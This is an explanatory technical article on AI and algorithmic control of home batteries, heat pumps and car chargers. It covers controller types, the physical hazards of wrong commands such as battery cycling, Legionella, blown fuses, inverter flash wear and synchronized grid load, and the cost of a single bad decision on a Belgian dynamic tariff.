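# Safe and reliable AI control of home batteries, heat pumps and car chargers

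## The equipment, the controllers and who commands what

Home energy management is the automatic control of the large electrical devices in a house: a battery, a heat pump and a charging point for an electric car, usually with solar panels on the roof. These devices can shift their consumption by some hours without anyone noticing. A battery stores electricity, a warm house and a tank of hot water store heat, and a car parked from six in the evening until seven in the morning needs only some of those hours to charge. Software uses this flexibility to run the devices when electricity is cheap or the sun is out, and increasingly to trade on electricity markets. Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues argued in *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning, model predictive control...* (2024) that doing this by hand soon becomes impractical because prices and sunshine change so often.

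A controller is the software that determines what the equipment should do. It may be anything from three lines of rules to a large language model. The energy manager is the box or program in the home that passes the controller's commands to the devices and reads their measurements. A setpoint is the target value a controller sets for a device, such as 5 kW of charging or water at 45 °C.

### Power, energy and price

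Kilowatts (kW) measure power, the rate at which electricity flows. Kilowatt-hours (kWh) measure energy, which is power multiplied by time. Tesla's *Powerwall 2 Brochure* (2019) lists a home battery with 13.5 kWh of usable capacity and a maximum continuous power of 5 kW. At that power, a full battery empties in 2.7 hours, and no controller can get a steady 10 kW out of it, however full it is. Fuses and cables limit how many kW a home can draw, and a car needs enough kWh to be ready by morning.

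One equation links the two, and nearly every controller that plans ahead contains some version of it:

new state of charge = old state of charge + efficiency × power × time ÷ capacity

State of charge is the energy in a battery as a share of its capacity. Ruddick and colleagues applied the equation to a car with a 60 kWh battery and 95% charging efficiency. Charging at 7.4 kW for 15 minutes adds 0.95 × 7.4 × 0.25 ÷ 60, or about 2.9 percentage points, so going from 40% to 80% takes about three hours and 25 minutes.

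A dynamic tariff passes on to the household the wholesale price of electricity, which changes every hour or more often. Suppliers usually publish each day's prices the afternoon before, so a controller can plan around them.

A peak charge is the part of the bill that depends on the highest power a home draws in a billing period rather than on the energy it uses. In the Belgian contract that Ruddick and colleagues took as their model, the charge is based on the month's highest quarter-hour average, so a single quarter-hour of high power use can raise the bill for the whole month.

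### What the devices do and what they accept

A home battery runs on direct current and house wiring carries alternating current, so an inverter converts between the two. Controllers send their commands to the inverter. They can usually set or cap the charging or discharging power, or set a minimum state of charge at which discharging stops. The battery's own electronics, called the battery management system, monitor the cells and disconnect them when voltage, current or temperature leaves the permitted range.

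Makers differ in how much of this they let others control. According to Netzero's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Tesla offers no direct control over how much a Powerwall exports to the grid. Netzero, whose app automates Powerwalls, therefore gives the battery a temporary rate plan, presumably one in which exporting pays, and the battery starts to export a few minutes later. Exporting stops when the battery's charge falls to the owner's backup reserve. An outside controller in this position sets a price, and Tesla's software determines the power in response.

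A heat pump moves heat from the outdoor air or the ground into the water that feeds the radiators and hot taps. It delivers about three kWh of heat for each kWh of electricity, and less when the water has to be hotter or the air outside is colder. Controllers usually change a temperature setpoint or close a relay contact that signals only "block", "run as usual" or "store extra heat"; they rarely set the heat pump's electrical power directly. The heat pump's firmware (its built-in software) determines when the compressor runs and how fast, so the controller has to estimate how much electricity a setpoint such as 45 °C will use. The firmware also enforces minimum running times and pauses between starts to protect the compressor, so a command can take effect several minutes late.

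A wallbox is a fixed home charging point for an electric car. In ordinary home charging, the charger itself is inside the car, and the wallbox only closes a switch and signals the highest current the car is allowed to draw, though the car may well draw less. Ruddick and colleagues tested their controllers on four working replicas of a home's electrical installation, each with a real battery and solar panels, and with electric heaters standing in for the household and the car. The simulated car's charging power ranged from 0 to 7.4 kW and tapered off as the car filled up, down to 1 kW at 100%.

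Real wallboxes can't charge at every power in that range. Under IEC 61851, the standard for the signal between wallbox and car, the lowest charging current is 6 amperes, which is about 1.4 kW on a single phase at 230 volts. If a controller requests 0.8 kW, the car charges at either zero or 1.4 kW. The basic signal also doesn't include the car's state of charge, so the controller has to get it from the driver or the car maker's cloud, and it may be out of date. GridMind's *Tesla Integration* describes a third-party service that reads vehicle data every two minutes while the car is charging, but only once an hour while it is asleep.

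### One command, from the cloud to the fuse

For example, an optimiser on a company's server might plan a winter night for a household on a dynamic tariff. In the afternoon, it combines the next day's prices with forecasts of the weather and the household's consumption. Electricity will be cheapest between two and four in the morning, so the optimiser schedules the battery to charge at 5 kW for those two hours. The energy manager then downloads the schedule.

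At two o'clock the energy manager reads the meter. The car is already charging at 7.4 kW and the heat pump is running, so charging the battery at 5 kW would exceed the grid limit, the most power a home may draw from or feed into the grid. The energy manager sends the inverter a setpoint of 3 kW instead. The inverter's firmware checks this value against its own limits, raises the current, and holds it steady by switching transistors thousands of times a second. If a cell gets too warm, the battery management system disconnects the battery, regardless of the schedule. If the energy manager miscalculated, the main fuse carries the excess current for a while and then cuts power to the house.

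| Level | What it settles | Typical speed |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud optimiser | The plan for the next day or two | Minutes to hours between plans |
| Energy manager | Setpoints, from the plan and the meter | About a second to a minute |
| Device firmware | Actual current, compressor speed | Milliseconds (inverter), seconds (wallbox), minutes (heat pump) |
| Hardware protection | Connected or disconnected | Milliseconds for a short circuit, up to an hour or more for a slight overload |

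These are orders of magnitude, and products vary widely around them, but the differences between levels matter in practice. GridMind, for example, reads live energy data from the cloud once every 60 seconds. That is too slow to keep a house under a grid limit when someone switches on the oven and the kettle, so a device inside the house has to do it.

Some systems run the optimiser on site instead of in the cloud. Tesla's *Opticaster* page describes software that does this and keeps working when the mobile connection drops. Tesla's servers send it price schedules and improvements. When a utility requests help a day ahead, the request goes to the local controller, which reworks the plan for that day.

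That utility also has a say over the battery. A virtual power plant is a pool of home devices that an operator runs as if they were one power station. According to Tesla's *Virtual Power Plants Worldwide*, when a grid operator declares an emergency, the company automatically prepares enrolled Powerwalls to send energy to the grid and updates these actions every few seconds. The Virgin Islands Energy Office's *Powerwalls Become a Power Plant* reports a first test in 2026 in which hundreds of home batteries together delivered 1 MW. An owner's backup reserve, a price optimiser's schedule and a grid operator's call for power may therefore apply to the same inverter at once, so whoever builds the system has to write down which takes priority.

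### Four kinds of controller

Fixed rules are the oldest kind of control. A rule-based controller might charge the battery when the panels produce more than the house uses, discharge it when the house uses more, and start charging the car at eleven at night. It needs a meter reading, a clock and a few thresholds. An engineer can check every branch before installation and know what command will follow from any input. Rules give no assurance about cost, though, and Jonah, Moses and colleagues (2026) note in *LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management* that fixed logic is hard to adapt when prices, weather or habits change. A computer can also write the rules. Ruddick and colleagues tried a method called TreeC, which searches in a simulation for a good decision tree, a branching list of conditions that a person can still check afterwards. The search needs a realistic simulation of the house.

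Model predictive control repeatedly optimises over a forecast, carries out the first step and then optimises again. It needs much more information: prices, forecasts of consumption and sunshine, and a model of the equipment, including how fast the house cools. Jonah and colleagues write out a scheduling problem of this general type for a day of 48 half-hours. The solver looks for the start times that minimise the cost of imported energy minus the payment for exported energy. Every appliance must run once and finish by its deadline, and the appliances' combined power must stay under a cap. Any schedule the solver returns is guaranteed to satisfy every constraint in the model, but the real house may differ from the model. For example, the forecast may have missed an oven, or the battery may have lost a tenth of its capacity. When no schedule satisfies all the constraints, the solver returns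 none, so the designer must decide in advance what happens in that case. Ruddick and colleagues note that building and maintaining the model is error-prone and may not be worth the money in a small system.

Reinforcement learning means learning a control policy by trial, guided by a numerical reward, which in a home might be the negative of the energy bill, minus penalties for a cold room or an uncharged car. The result is typically a neural network that turns current measurements into a setpoint almost at once, without running a solver. Training does not require an explicit model of the house, but it does require experience, either in a real home or in a simulator good enough to replace one. The reward penalises violations during training but does not rule them out. Ruddick and colleagues point out that even a policy trained in a simulator and then frozen is not guaranteed to be safe in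 every situation it may meet, so they add a safety layer between the policy and the device. This is code that changes or rejects commands that break a stated constraint. Any guarantee comes from that code, and only if someone has written the constraints correctly.

A language-model agent is a large language model that calls software tools to read data and issue commands. It lets people type requests such as "Car full by seven, nothing noisy at night", which are awkward to enter into an optimiser. How much the model then decides varies widely between designs. *Large Language Model Interface for Home Energy Management Systems* (Michelon, Zhou and Morstyn, 2025) uses the model only to question the resident and fill in eight parameters, such as arrival time and temperature limits, after which a conventional optimiser runs the devices. Jonah and colleagues let the model itself pick the slot in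 which an appliance starts. Their agent has tools that fetch half-hourly prices, a weather forecast, an estimate of solar output and the cheapest windows for a given running time, and others that commit an appliance to a start slot or report a request as impossible.

In another design, described in *Agentic AI Home Energy Management System* (2025), a coordinating model passes requests to agents that each handle one appliance, and reads the resident's calendar to find out when the car has to be ready. *Context-aware LLM-based AI Agents for Human-centered Energy Management Systems in Smart Buildings* (2025) also covers direct orders, such as setting the air conditioning to 20 degrees or turning off every appliance in the kitchen. All these agents need accurate tools and clear instructions. They typically take seconds to answer, so they can write a schedule but cannot regulate power from moment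 to moment. A language model alone offers no guarantees about the numbers it sends. After testing five models, Jonah and colleagues recommend the approach only if an independent validator checks every schedule before it reaches a device. This safety layer accepts or rejects each schedule and never alters it.

### What "AI" means on the box, and how many homes have one

Companies use the term "AI" for most of this. In July 2026 Tesla launched Tesla Home, which controls the battery, solar panels, wallbox and smart circuit breakers and, according to the company, makes "hundreds of decisions" a day. Electrek's *Tesla launches 'Tesla Home' with Opticaster AI to cut power bills* describes it as largely a new name and interface for Opticaster, which the outlet had been covering for five years. Tesla calls Opticaster an artificial intelligence engine and explains on the Opticaster page that its algorithms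 use classical statistics, machine learning and numerical optimisation to forecast consumption and generation, optimise dispatch and manage loads. Learned models probably do the forecasting and an optimiser sets the battery's power, although Tesla does not specify which method does which task. Tesla Home also uses AI to summarise what the system is doing and why. A faulty summary would mislead the owner but would not affect the equipment, because this feature does not control it.

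PowerSync is a free add-on for the home-automation platform Home Assistant. According to PowerSync's *Intelligent battery optimisation for Home Assistant*, it uses linear programming, a standard mathematical optimisation technique, to plan 48 hours ahead.

A controller's label matters less than which component picks the setpoint. When a learned forecast is wrong, an optimiser produces a poor plan that still respects the limits in its model. A learned policy or language model that picks the setpoint can output any number its interface accepts, unless other code stops it. The clearest examples of such controllers are still the research systems described above.

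A few companies own most of the products with large fleets, and the fleet sizes are the companies' own counts. 1KOMMA5°, founded in Hamburg in 2021, sells solar panels, batteries, heat pumps and car chargers, along with control software called Heartbeat AI. Customers can connect its energy manager, a small box, themselves, but they must also have a smart meter and the company's dynamic tariff. In March 2026 pv magazine Australia reported the company's figures of 60,000 systems, 600 MW of flexible capacity and more than 4.8 million trading decisions a day. By May, ESS News' *1Komma5° achieves 1 GW of shiftable load with its virtual power plant* (2026) put the number of systems at over 100,000. 1KOMMA5°'s own announcement, *The power of a nuclear power plant* (2026), gave the 1 GW figure but did not name a control method.

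There is some reason to doubt these numbers. 1KOMMA5° (2025) had already claimed 4.8 million decisions a day in May 2025, with around 50,000 systems. That is 96 decisions per system per day, the number of quarter-hours in a day, so a "trading decision" is probably one choice for one home and one fifteen-minute slot. The total also seems to have stayed the same while the fleet grew. The capacity figures come out at about 10 kW per system on all three dates, which looks more like the number of systems multiplied by a standard value than a measurement. The company also gave German legislators a lower count of its systems in May 2026, the same month as the gigawatt figure. In its *Stellungnahme Entwurf des Strom-Versorgungssicherheits- und Kapazitätengesetzes (StromVKG)* (2026), a comment on a draft law about reserve capacity, it described itself as operating several thousand systems in Germany.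 The two counts may use different definitions, since the company also works in other countries and may have meant only the systems it sells into particular markets, but it doesn't explain the difference in either place.

Other companies report fleets of the same size or larger. Solarserver's *Kiwigrid will virtuelles Kraftwerk für Europa aufbauen* (2026) reports that Kiwigrid, a German maker of energy managers, had 100,000 of them in June 2026 by its own count and plans to start using them as a virtual power plant in January 2027. Tesla's *1 Million Powerwalls Installed Worldwide* (2025) announced the millionth unit in September 2025. Tesla says Opticaster runs on all of them. Far fewer respond to a grid operator. EVwire, reporting on Tesla's 2025 impact report, puts the number in virtual power plants at more than 213,000 at the end of 2025. Murray's *Flexa on what Germany's 23GWh of home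 batteries entering the market means* (2026) reported in September that a change in regulation is opening Germany's energy markets to 23 GWh of home batteries.

Because these fleets are so large, a change to the controller affects a great many homes. In April 2025 Tesla released version 25.10 of its Powerwall software. Tesla's *Energy Support* explains in one sentence that, for customers with low export prices, the battery might now delay charging from the grid and wait for solar power.

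## Physical harm from a wrong command

A controller can do harm only through the commands its devices accept, so a list of hazards starts with those commands. For each command, an engineer asks what happens if its value is too high or too low, if the command arrives too late, too often or never, and if thousands of other homes act on it in the same minute. Chemical engineers have asked similar questions about their plants since the 1960s, in what they call a hazard and operability study.

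Setting a wallbox's charging current too high overheats a cable or blows the main fuse. Setting it too low leaves the car empty in the morning, and changing it repeatedly wears out the switch inside the wallbox.

Each answer should state how the harm happens, how long it takes, what stops it, and whether anyone can undo it. The time until harm determines who or what can still step in. If an overload takes twenty minutes to blow a fuse, the energy manager can easily act in time, but residents who are asleep can't. Bacteria in a hot-water tank take days or weeks to become harmful, so a daily check is enough. What stops the harm is the easiest part to get wrong, because some protections are settings that the controller can change. For example, a minimum state of charge gives no protection if the controller has permission to set it to zero.

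### Batteries

The battery management system handles most of the commands that sound dangerous. *Thermal Safety Frontiers in Electrochemical Energy Storage* explains that it disconnects cells that leave their permitted range and balances the charge between cells. The system also prevents a controller from charging a full battery, and it restricts charging near freezing, when metallic lithium can build up inside a cell, permanently reduce its capacity and eventually short-circuit it.

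*A Review of Failure Modes and Safety Strategies of Lithium‐Ion Batteries* notes that built-in safeguards have not always prevented dangerous outcomes, particularly in large or densely packed systems. A controller should therefore stay within the limits by itself, with the battery management system as a backup.

Permitted commands can also cause harm that builds up over time. Suppose a noisy price forecast keeps crossing a threshold, and the controller switches a 13.5 kWh battery between charging and discharging at 5 kW every quarter of an hour. Over a day the battery discharges 12 × 5 = 60 kWh, or 4.4 full cycles. If its cells last for 6,000 full cycles, one cycle a day would wear them out in about 16 years and 4.4 a day in less than four. The true loss is probably smaller, since shallow cycles usually wear lithium-ion cells less than deep ones. Voltage, current and temperature stay normal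 throughout, so the battery management system doesn't intervene. *Standards and Regulations for Battery Management Systems in Germany* counts a long battery life among the system's tasks, but the electronics can't detect whether a cycle is useful.

They can't protect the household's reserve either. A fridge, a router and a heating pump might together draw 300 W during a power cut. A full 13.5 kWh battery runs them for 45 hours, and a 20% reserve runs them for nine. For someone who depends on a breathing machine at home, an empty battery could be the most serious hazard on the list. The risk is higher during a grid emergency, when a power cut is more likely and an operator asks home batteries to export.

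### What failed in large battery systems

The best public figures on battery failures come from installations much larger than home batteries. Since 2021, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit research organisation in the United States, has kept a database of incidents in which a battery system failure increased the safety risk, typically through fire or explosion. EPRI (2024), produced with the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and TWAICE, a company that sells battery-monitoring software, classified the causes of 26 of the 81 incidents then in the database. The others had too little information to classify. The analysts used the cause named by a published investigation where there was one, and otherwise relied on public technical details, interviews and their own engineering judgement.

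They classified each incident by the stage at which the mistake arose (design, manufacturing, assembly or operation) and by the part that failed (cells and modules, controls, or other equipment such as cabling, cooling and fire suppression). Controls include sensors, logic circuits and communications, from the battery management system up to the controller of the whole plant, so the category covers both a faulty temperature sensor and an operating limit that someone set too wide.

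Only three of the 26 incidents began in the cells. *Public Battery Field Data* (2026) gives this share as 12%. EPRI gives 11%, possibly because it counted two incidents under two headings each, for a total of 28. Assembly was the most common root cause, accounting for 10 of the 26 incidents according to Utility Dive.

Controls contributed to at least eight incidents, or 31%. EPRI traced every failure during operation to the controls, and seven of those happened in South Korea in 2018 and 2019. The eighth incident was the fire at the Elkhorn battery in Moss Landing, California, in September 2022. A badly installed vent shield had let rainwater into the enclosure, which caused electrical arcing. The system had raised alarms about lost insulation two days before the fire, but they did not reach the operator properly. EPRI therefore recorded both an assembly failure in the enclosure and a design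 failure in the controls.

The South Korean cases are less clear. Many of the batteries had been charged beyond the recommended limit shortly before they caught fire, and a significant fraction were charged above 90%. EPRI acknowledges that defective cells may also have been to blame, but the evidence wasn't good enough to tell. It attributed these incidents to the controls because narrower limits could have prevented them. The share of incidents attributed to controls therefore depends partly on how EPRI classified unclear cases, and fires tend to destroy evidence of manufacturing defects.

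There are other reasons for caution. EC&M's *What's Causing Storage Battery Failures and Fires?* (2024) reports that none of the 16 classified incidents from the latest three years began in the cells, but it also mentions research by Clean Energy Associates in which almost a third of 1,300 manufacturing defects involved cells. TWAICE also sells the kind of monitoring that the study recommends.

None of these shares can be applied directly to homes. EPRI's *BESS Failure Incident Database* does not cover failures of residential systems. A home battery usually leaves the factory largely assembled, so an installer has less to get wrong on site. The failure rate relative to installed capacity also fell by 99% between 2018 and 2025, according to EPRI.

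The mechanism does carry over to homes. An upper limit on the state of charge is a safety setting, so a controller that can raise it performs a safety function. *Pathways to Improved Energy Storage Reliability* (EPRI, 2024) reports a survey of utilities that own, run or buy power from more than 4 GW of storage. The utilities said that inverters and cooling systems were the main causes of downtime, and that the inverter faults involved firmware and communication as well as components. They were also worried that control systems from different suppliers often failed to work together. Homes share this problem, because the optimiser, energy manager, inverter and battery may easily come from four companies.

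### Heat pumps, hot water and cold rooms

A compressor wears most when it starts, before oil has reached all its moving parts. The firmware's minimum pause between starts limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. A pause that allows one start every 20 minutes still permits 72 a day, many times what a well-adjusted heat pump needs in steady winter weather. A controller that raises and lowers the setpoint with every small price change could cause nearly that many starts without breaking any firmware rule.

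Many outdoor heat pump units contain heating water, and their firmware runs the circulation pump in freezing weather to keep that water moving. If a controller saves electricity by opening the heat pump's smart circuit breaker, it also turns off this frost protection, and the water may freeze and burst the heat exchanger within one night. Lowering the setpoint is much safer because the unit keeps its power.

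A heat pump melts ice on its outdoor unit by running in reverse for a few minutes and drawing heat from the house. If the controller has closed the valves in most rooms, too little warm water may be circulating to melt all the ice.

A controller that keeps hot water too cool can expose people to Legionella, bacteria that cause a severe form of pneumonia. They multiply in lukewarm water, roughly between 20 and 45 °C, and die at around 60 °C. A heat pump uses less electricity when the water is cooler, so an optimiser that minimises only the energy bill will tend to keep the tank lukewarm and put off the periodic heating to 60 °C. Many heat pumps have their own programme for this heating, but a controller that takes over the schedule may override it. Reheating the tank kills the bacteria but doesn't help anyone who has already inhaled them in the shower. Storing cheap electricity as very hot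 water creates the opposite danger, since water at 60 °C scalds skin within seconds. A mixing valve on the tank's outlet prevents this if the installer has fitted one.

How quickly rooms become too cold depends on the house. With the heating off, the indoor temperature approximately follows

T = T_out + (T_start − T_out) × e^(−t/τ)

where T_out is the outdoor temperature, t is the time since the heating stopped and τ is the house's time constant, the time it takes to lose 63% of the difference between indoors and outdoors. At 0 °C outside, a house with a time constant of 50 hours cools from 20 to 18 °C in 5.3 hours. A leaky house with a time constant of 20 hours takes 2.1 hours, and only 1.4 hours at −10 °C. The World Health Organization's housing guidelines of 2018 give 18 °C as a safe winter temperature for the general population and note that old or ill people may need more. A three-hour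 pause can therefore be harmless in one house and unsafe in the one next door. Recovery may be slow as well, because on the coldest days a heat pump has little capacity to spare.

An optimising controller makes this hazard more likely even when it works properly. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Heat Pump Control* (Zhang, Frison and colleagues, 2024) treats heating as a problem of minimising energy use while keeping the room above a minimum temperature, and points out that the best solution lies at the edge of what the constraint allows. Every tenth of a degree above the minimum uses extra electricity, so a successful controller will keep the room close to the coldest permitted temperature. If the thermometer then reads one degree too high, the room will be about one degree below the minimum.

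The form of the constraint matters too. In the general framework that Zhang and colleagues use, the limit applies to an expected total:

E[Σ γ^t × C_t] ≤ D

C_t is the penalty at time step t, γ is a discount factor that gives later steps less weight, and D is the permitted total. Suppose the penalty is the number of degrees below 20 °C in each hour and D is 10. Ignoring the discount, either ten hours at 19 °C or two hours at 15 °C would use up the allowance. A single night could be worse still, because the limit applies to E, the average over many possible runs. A healthy adult in warm clothes may tolerate that, but a frail occupant needs the minimum temperature to apply at every moment, with a margin for the thermometer's error.

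### Wallboxes, cables and the main fuse

The 6 A minimum makes it hard to charge a car from a small solar surplus. A controller that always rounds down to zero leaves the car uncharged after a cloudy day, but switching between zero and 6 A to match the surplus on average wears out the contactor, the heavy switch that connects the car.

If a wallbox's contactor switches once every two minutes during six hours of mixed sun and cloud, it operates 180 times a day. At that rate, a contactor rated for 50,000 operations under load would reach that number in about nine months. Contacts that open under full current produce an arc, so the wallbox can reduce wear by telling the car to stop drawing current first. Some cars also stop responding after repeated interruptions until someone unplugs them and plugs them in again. The owner may then find the car uncharged in the morning even though the log shows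 a correct command.

Cable heating rises with the square of the current, so a cable rated for 16 A produces four times as much heat at 32 A. Normally the installer sets a maximum in the wallbox that matches the cable, and a circuit breaker backs it up. If that maximum is an ordinary software setting that the controller can rewrite, only the breaker protects the cable from a wrong command.

The main fuse carries the combined current of all the appliances in the house. On a single-phase connection at 230 V, a wallbox at 7.4 kW, a battery charging at 5 kW, a heat pump at 3 kW and a cooker at 4 kW draw about 84 A together, which is 1.34 times the rating of a 63 A fuse. A common type of fuse must carry 1.25 times its rating for an hour without blowing and must blow within an hour at 1.6 times, so at 84 A it might blow early in the evening or last all evening. While it holds, the cables and terminals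 get hotter than they should.

Fuses and breakers tripped in Ruddick and colleagues' trial in Brussels. A blown main fuse prevents a fire, but it also cuts power to the freezer, the heating and any medical equipment, sometimes until an electrician with permission to open the sealed fuse box arrives. Fuses are a backup for when the energy manager fails to keep the house under its grid limit, so a controller that routinely relies on them is badly designed.

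### Settings that wear out the memory

A controller can destroy an inverter with commands that are individually correct. Many home inverters accept commands over Modbus, an industrial protocol in which software reads and writes numbered memory locations called registers. Some registers hold a temporary setpoint, while others hold a permanent setting that the inverter stores in flash memory so that it survives a power cut. Flash memory tolerates only a limited number of rewrites, so a controller that keeps rewriting a permanent setting can wear the memory out.

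The German inverter maker SMA (2018) warned in its Modbus manual for several product lines, including Sunny Boy Storage battery inverters, that most writable parameters are intended for long-term storage and that changing them cyclically "leads to destruction of the flash memory". SMA repeats the warning in its April 2024 manual for newer home and commercial inverters. However, software may change the parameters that grid operators use to control or limit the system's power as often as necessary, and SMA tells its customers to use these for automated remote control.

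The warning doesn't include a write limit, but typical figures for flash memory allow a rough estimate. If a memory block withstands 100,000 rewrites and the inverter always uses the same block, a controller that writes every ten seconds wears it out in less than 12 days. Writing once a minute wears it out in about 69 days, and writing every 15 minutes does so in almost three years. The memory lasts longer if the inverter spreads its writes over several blocks.

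This mistake is easy to make because both kinds of register accept the same command and respond in the same way. In *Modbus write register settings sma battery invertor using service modbus.write_register*, a Home Assistant user describes learning the difference after most of a day on the phone with SMA's support. SMA's register list for that home battery inverter marks the sensitive registers with a yellow exclamation mark, and the warning against cyclical writing appears when the reader hovers over the mark. A language model or a programmer working from a plain-text copy of the list would probably miss the warning. Developers therefore need to check every register they write to against the maker's documentation and keep permanent settings out of the control loop.

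### Thousands of homes in the same minute

Some commands that are harmless in one home become dangerous when thousands of homes carry them out at once. When a cheap tariff begins at two in the morning, the controllers on that tariff may all start charging at that moment. If 10,000 wallboxes switch on at 7.4 kW, demand rises by 74 MW within seconds. Batteries can produce a bigger step, because switching from discharging at 5 kW to charging at 5 kW changes the load by 10 kW per battery, or 100 MW for 10,000 batteries.

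Grid operators have to match supply and demand continuously, and the grid's frequency drifts when they don't. In continental Europe they keep enough fast reserve to cover a sudden loss of 3,000 MW, so a 74 MW step on its own is manageable. About 405,000 wallboxes switching on together would use up the whole reserve. But if 1KOMMA5°'s figure of 1 GW is right, a faulty update that switched on all of its customers' flexible devices at once would use a third of it. The step might also coincide with the failure of a power station, which the reserve is meant to cover.

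The step is smaller if each wallbox waits a random time between 0 and 600 seconds before it starts. On average, about 17 of the 10,000 wallboxes then start each second, and demand rises by 74 MW ÷ 600 s, or about 0.12 MW a second. The increase varies slightly by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.03 MW from one second to the next, but power stations and grid batteries can easily follow such a ramp.

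In Britain, the Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021 require home charge points to apply a random delay of up to 600 seconds by default. The maximum must be remotely adjustable to 1,800 seconds, which would reduce the average ramp in the example to 0.04 MW a second. Owners can override the delay when they need to charge at once. The regulations cover only charge points, so a controller that also runs batteries and heat pumps needs its own delay for those.

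The random delay has to differ between homes. If every device generates its random number from the same clock time with the same formula, they will all wait the same time, and the sudden change in demand will only happen later. Devices also need a delay when power returns after an outage, since thousands of cold houses and half-charged cars would otherwise draw full power while engineers are trying to restore the grid.

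Staggering the start times does not reduce the total load, which still reaches 74 MW after ten minutes. A neighbourhood transformer rated at 400 kVA can supply about 54 wallboxes at 7.4 kW, with no capacity left for other household use. It tolerates a short overload, but several hours of overload every night would age its insulation. Avoiding this requires giving homes different charging hours or reducing their charging power. Germany allows grid operators to reduce the power of home devices.

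Some operators publish a live imbalance price, which reflects whether the grid has too much or too little electricity. If the published price is a few minutes old and many batteries react to it at full power, they may turn a shortage into a surplus. The price then reverses, and the batteries follow. A random delay may not be enough to prevent this, because the batteries are responding to the effects of their own earlier response. Smaller reactions and slower changes in power would help more.

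Large batteries disturbed the grid in California in 2022. EPRI's paper on storage reliability cites a report on these events by NERC, the body responsible for grid reliability in North America. The causes included poor commissioning, inadequate monitoring and batteries that did not reliably stay connected through brief disturbances. EPRI does not list prices among the causes, but the events show that many inverters with the same weakness can fail together.

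### The hazards side by side

The times in the table are order-of-magnitude estimates for a typical home. Anyone building a system should replace them with figures for the actual devices, starting with the rows where the harm is irreversible and there is no reliable safeguard against it.

| Hazard | Mechanism | Time until harm | What stops it | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery beyond its limits | Too much power, or charging when full or freezing | Seconds to hours | Inverter and battery management system | Yes if they act in time; cell damage is permanent |
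| Needless battery cycling | Repeated switching between charging and discharging | Months to years | Nothing, unless the energy manager limits cycles | No |
| Empty battery reserve | Discharge before a power cut | At the next power cut | Reserve setting, if the controller can't change it | The battery recharges; harm during the cut may be permanent |
| Compressor wear | Frequent starts | Months to years | Firmware's minimum pause, partly | No |
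| Frozen heat pump | Power cut off in freezing weather | Hours | Frost protection, only while the unit has power | Only by repair |
| Bacteria in hot water | Tank kept lukewarm | Days to weeks | Heat pump's own hygiene programme, if active | Reheating cleans the tank; it doesn't cure an infection |
| Scalding | Tank heated to store cheap electricity | Seconds at the tap | Mixing valve, if fitted | No |
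| Cold rooms | Heating blocked or minimum set too low | One to several hours | Energy manager, if it enforces a minimum | Rooms warm up again; illness may not pass |
| Uncharged car | Requests below 6 A, or a car that stops responding | By departure | Energy manager, if it checks progress | Yes, given time |
| Worn wallbox switch | Frequent switching under load | Months to years | Minimum on and off times, if the wallbox has them | Only by replacement |
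| Overheated cable | Charging current above the cable's rating | Minutes to hours | Installer's limit in the wallbox, then the breaker | Damaged insulation needs replacing |
| Blown main fuse | Several devices at full power | Minutes to more than an hour | Energy manager | Yes, once someone replaces the fuse |
| Worn inverter memory | Permanent settings rewritten in a loop | Days to years | Nothing, unless the energy manager blocks those writes | Only by repair or replacement |
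| Sudden load on the grid | Many homes reacting to one signal | Seconds for frequency, hours for a transformer | Random delay for the step, staggered hours for the total | Usually; transformer ageing is permanent |

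## How a wrong decision reaches the bill

A wrong command can cost the household money even if it harms no person or device. Owners often miss the error because the bill arrives weeks later and combines thousands of decisions into one sum. Calculating the cost of a single decision requires a formula for the whole bill.

### The bill as a formula

Ruddick and colleagues calculated the bills in their Brussels trial from a large Belgian supplier's dynamic contract, on the terms of April 2024. Slightly rearranged, the bill is

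bill = Σ (import × import price) − Σ (export × export price) + Σ (import × €0.114) + Σ (monthly peak × €3.50) + fixed fee

Import and export are the kWh that cross the meter in each interval. Both prices are based on the day-ahead price, which European power exchanges set by auction for each interval of the following day. The import price is the day-ahead price plus €0.011 per kWh, with 6% VAT added when that sum is positive. The export price is the day-ahead price minus €0.009 per kWh. The €0.114 covers network charges and taxes on each imported kWh. The monthly peak is the month's highest quarter-hour average in kW, with a minimum of 2.5 kW. The fixed fee is €115.84 a year.

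At a day-ahead price of 8 cents, this household pays 21.0 cents for a kWh from the grid and gets 7.1 cents for one it exports. Exporting a kWh at noon and buying it back in the evening at the same wholesale price therefore costs about 14 cents.

The household earns money by consuming only when the wholesale price falls below −12.5 cents per kWh. At −10 cents, it still pays 2.5 cents for each kWh it imports and 10.9 cents for each kWh it exports. A controller that uses only whether the wholesale price is above or below zero will make the wrong decision in many of the hours with negative prices.

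The contract's figures are more than two years old. Flanders has charged households for their peaks since January 2023, according to the region's energy regulator (Vlaamse Nutsregulator, 2025). The regulator's *Vereenvoudigde tarieflijsten elek 2025* lists rates of €48.87 to €56.93 per kW per year before VAT, depending on the area. The rate applies to the average of the monthly peaks, so each kW of a month's peak adds a twelfth of it, or €4.07 to €4.74. The contract's €3.50 is therefore on the low side. Its 2.5 kW minimum matches the 2025 tariffs. The regulator's *Tarieflijst periodieke distributienettarieven 2025* gives a minimum contribution of €133.11 a year for the Imewo area, which is 2.5 times that area's rate.

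ODE's *Distributienettarieven 2026 gekend!* (2025) reports that an average family's electricity network charges fall by €20, or 4%, in 2026. Most of the drop in what grid operators may collect comes from lower public-service costs, so the peak rates may have changed differently. An installer needs the current rates for the customer's area.

### One bad quarter-hour

Suppose a house's highest quarter-hour average so far this month is 4 kW. One evening the controller starts charging the car while the cooker is on, and the house averages 9 kW for 15 minutes. The monthly peak rises by 5 kW, which adds €17.50 to the bill at €3.50 per kW. At the Flemish rates for 2025, it would add between €20.36 and €23.72 before VAT.

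The house used 9 kW × 0.25 h = 2.25 kWh in that quarter-hour. Moving 2.25 kWh to an hour when electricity costs €0.10 per kWh less saves €0.225. One mistake therefore cancels the savings from about 78 good decisions of the same size.

A high success rate gives little protection against this. If a controller makes one such decision a day and gets 99 in 100 right, it will still make at least one mistake in about a quarter of months. In a month with one mistake, the other 29 decisions save €6.53 in total, but the household still ends up almost €11 worse off. Further mistakes in the same month cost nothing extra unless they push the peak above 9 kW, because the peak has already risen.

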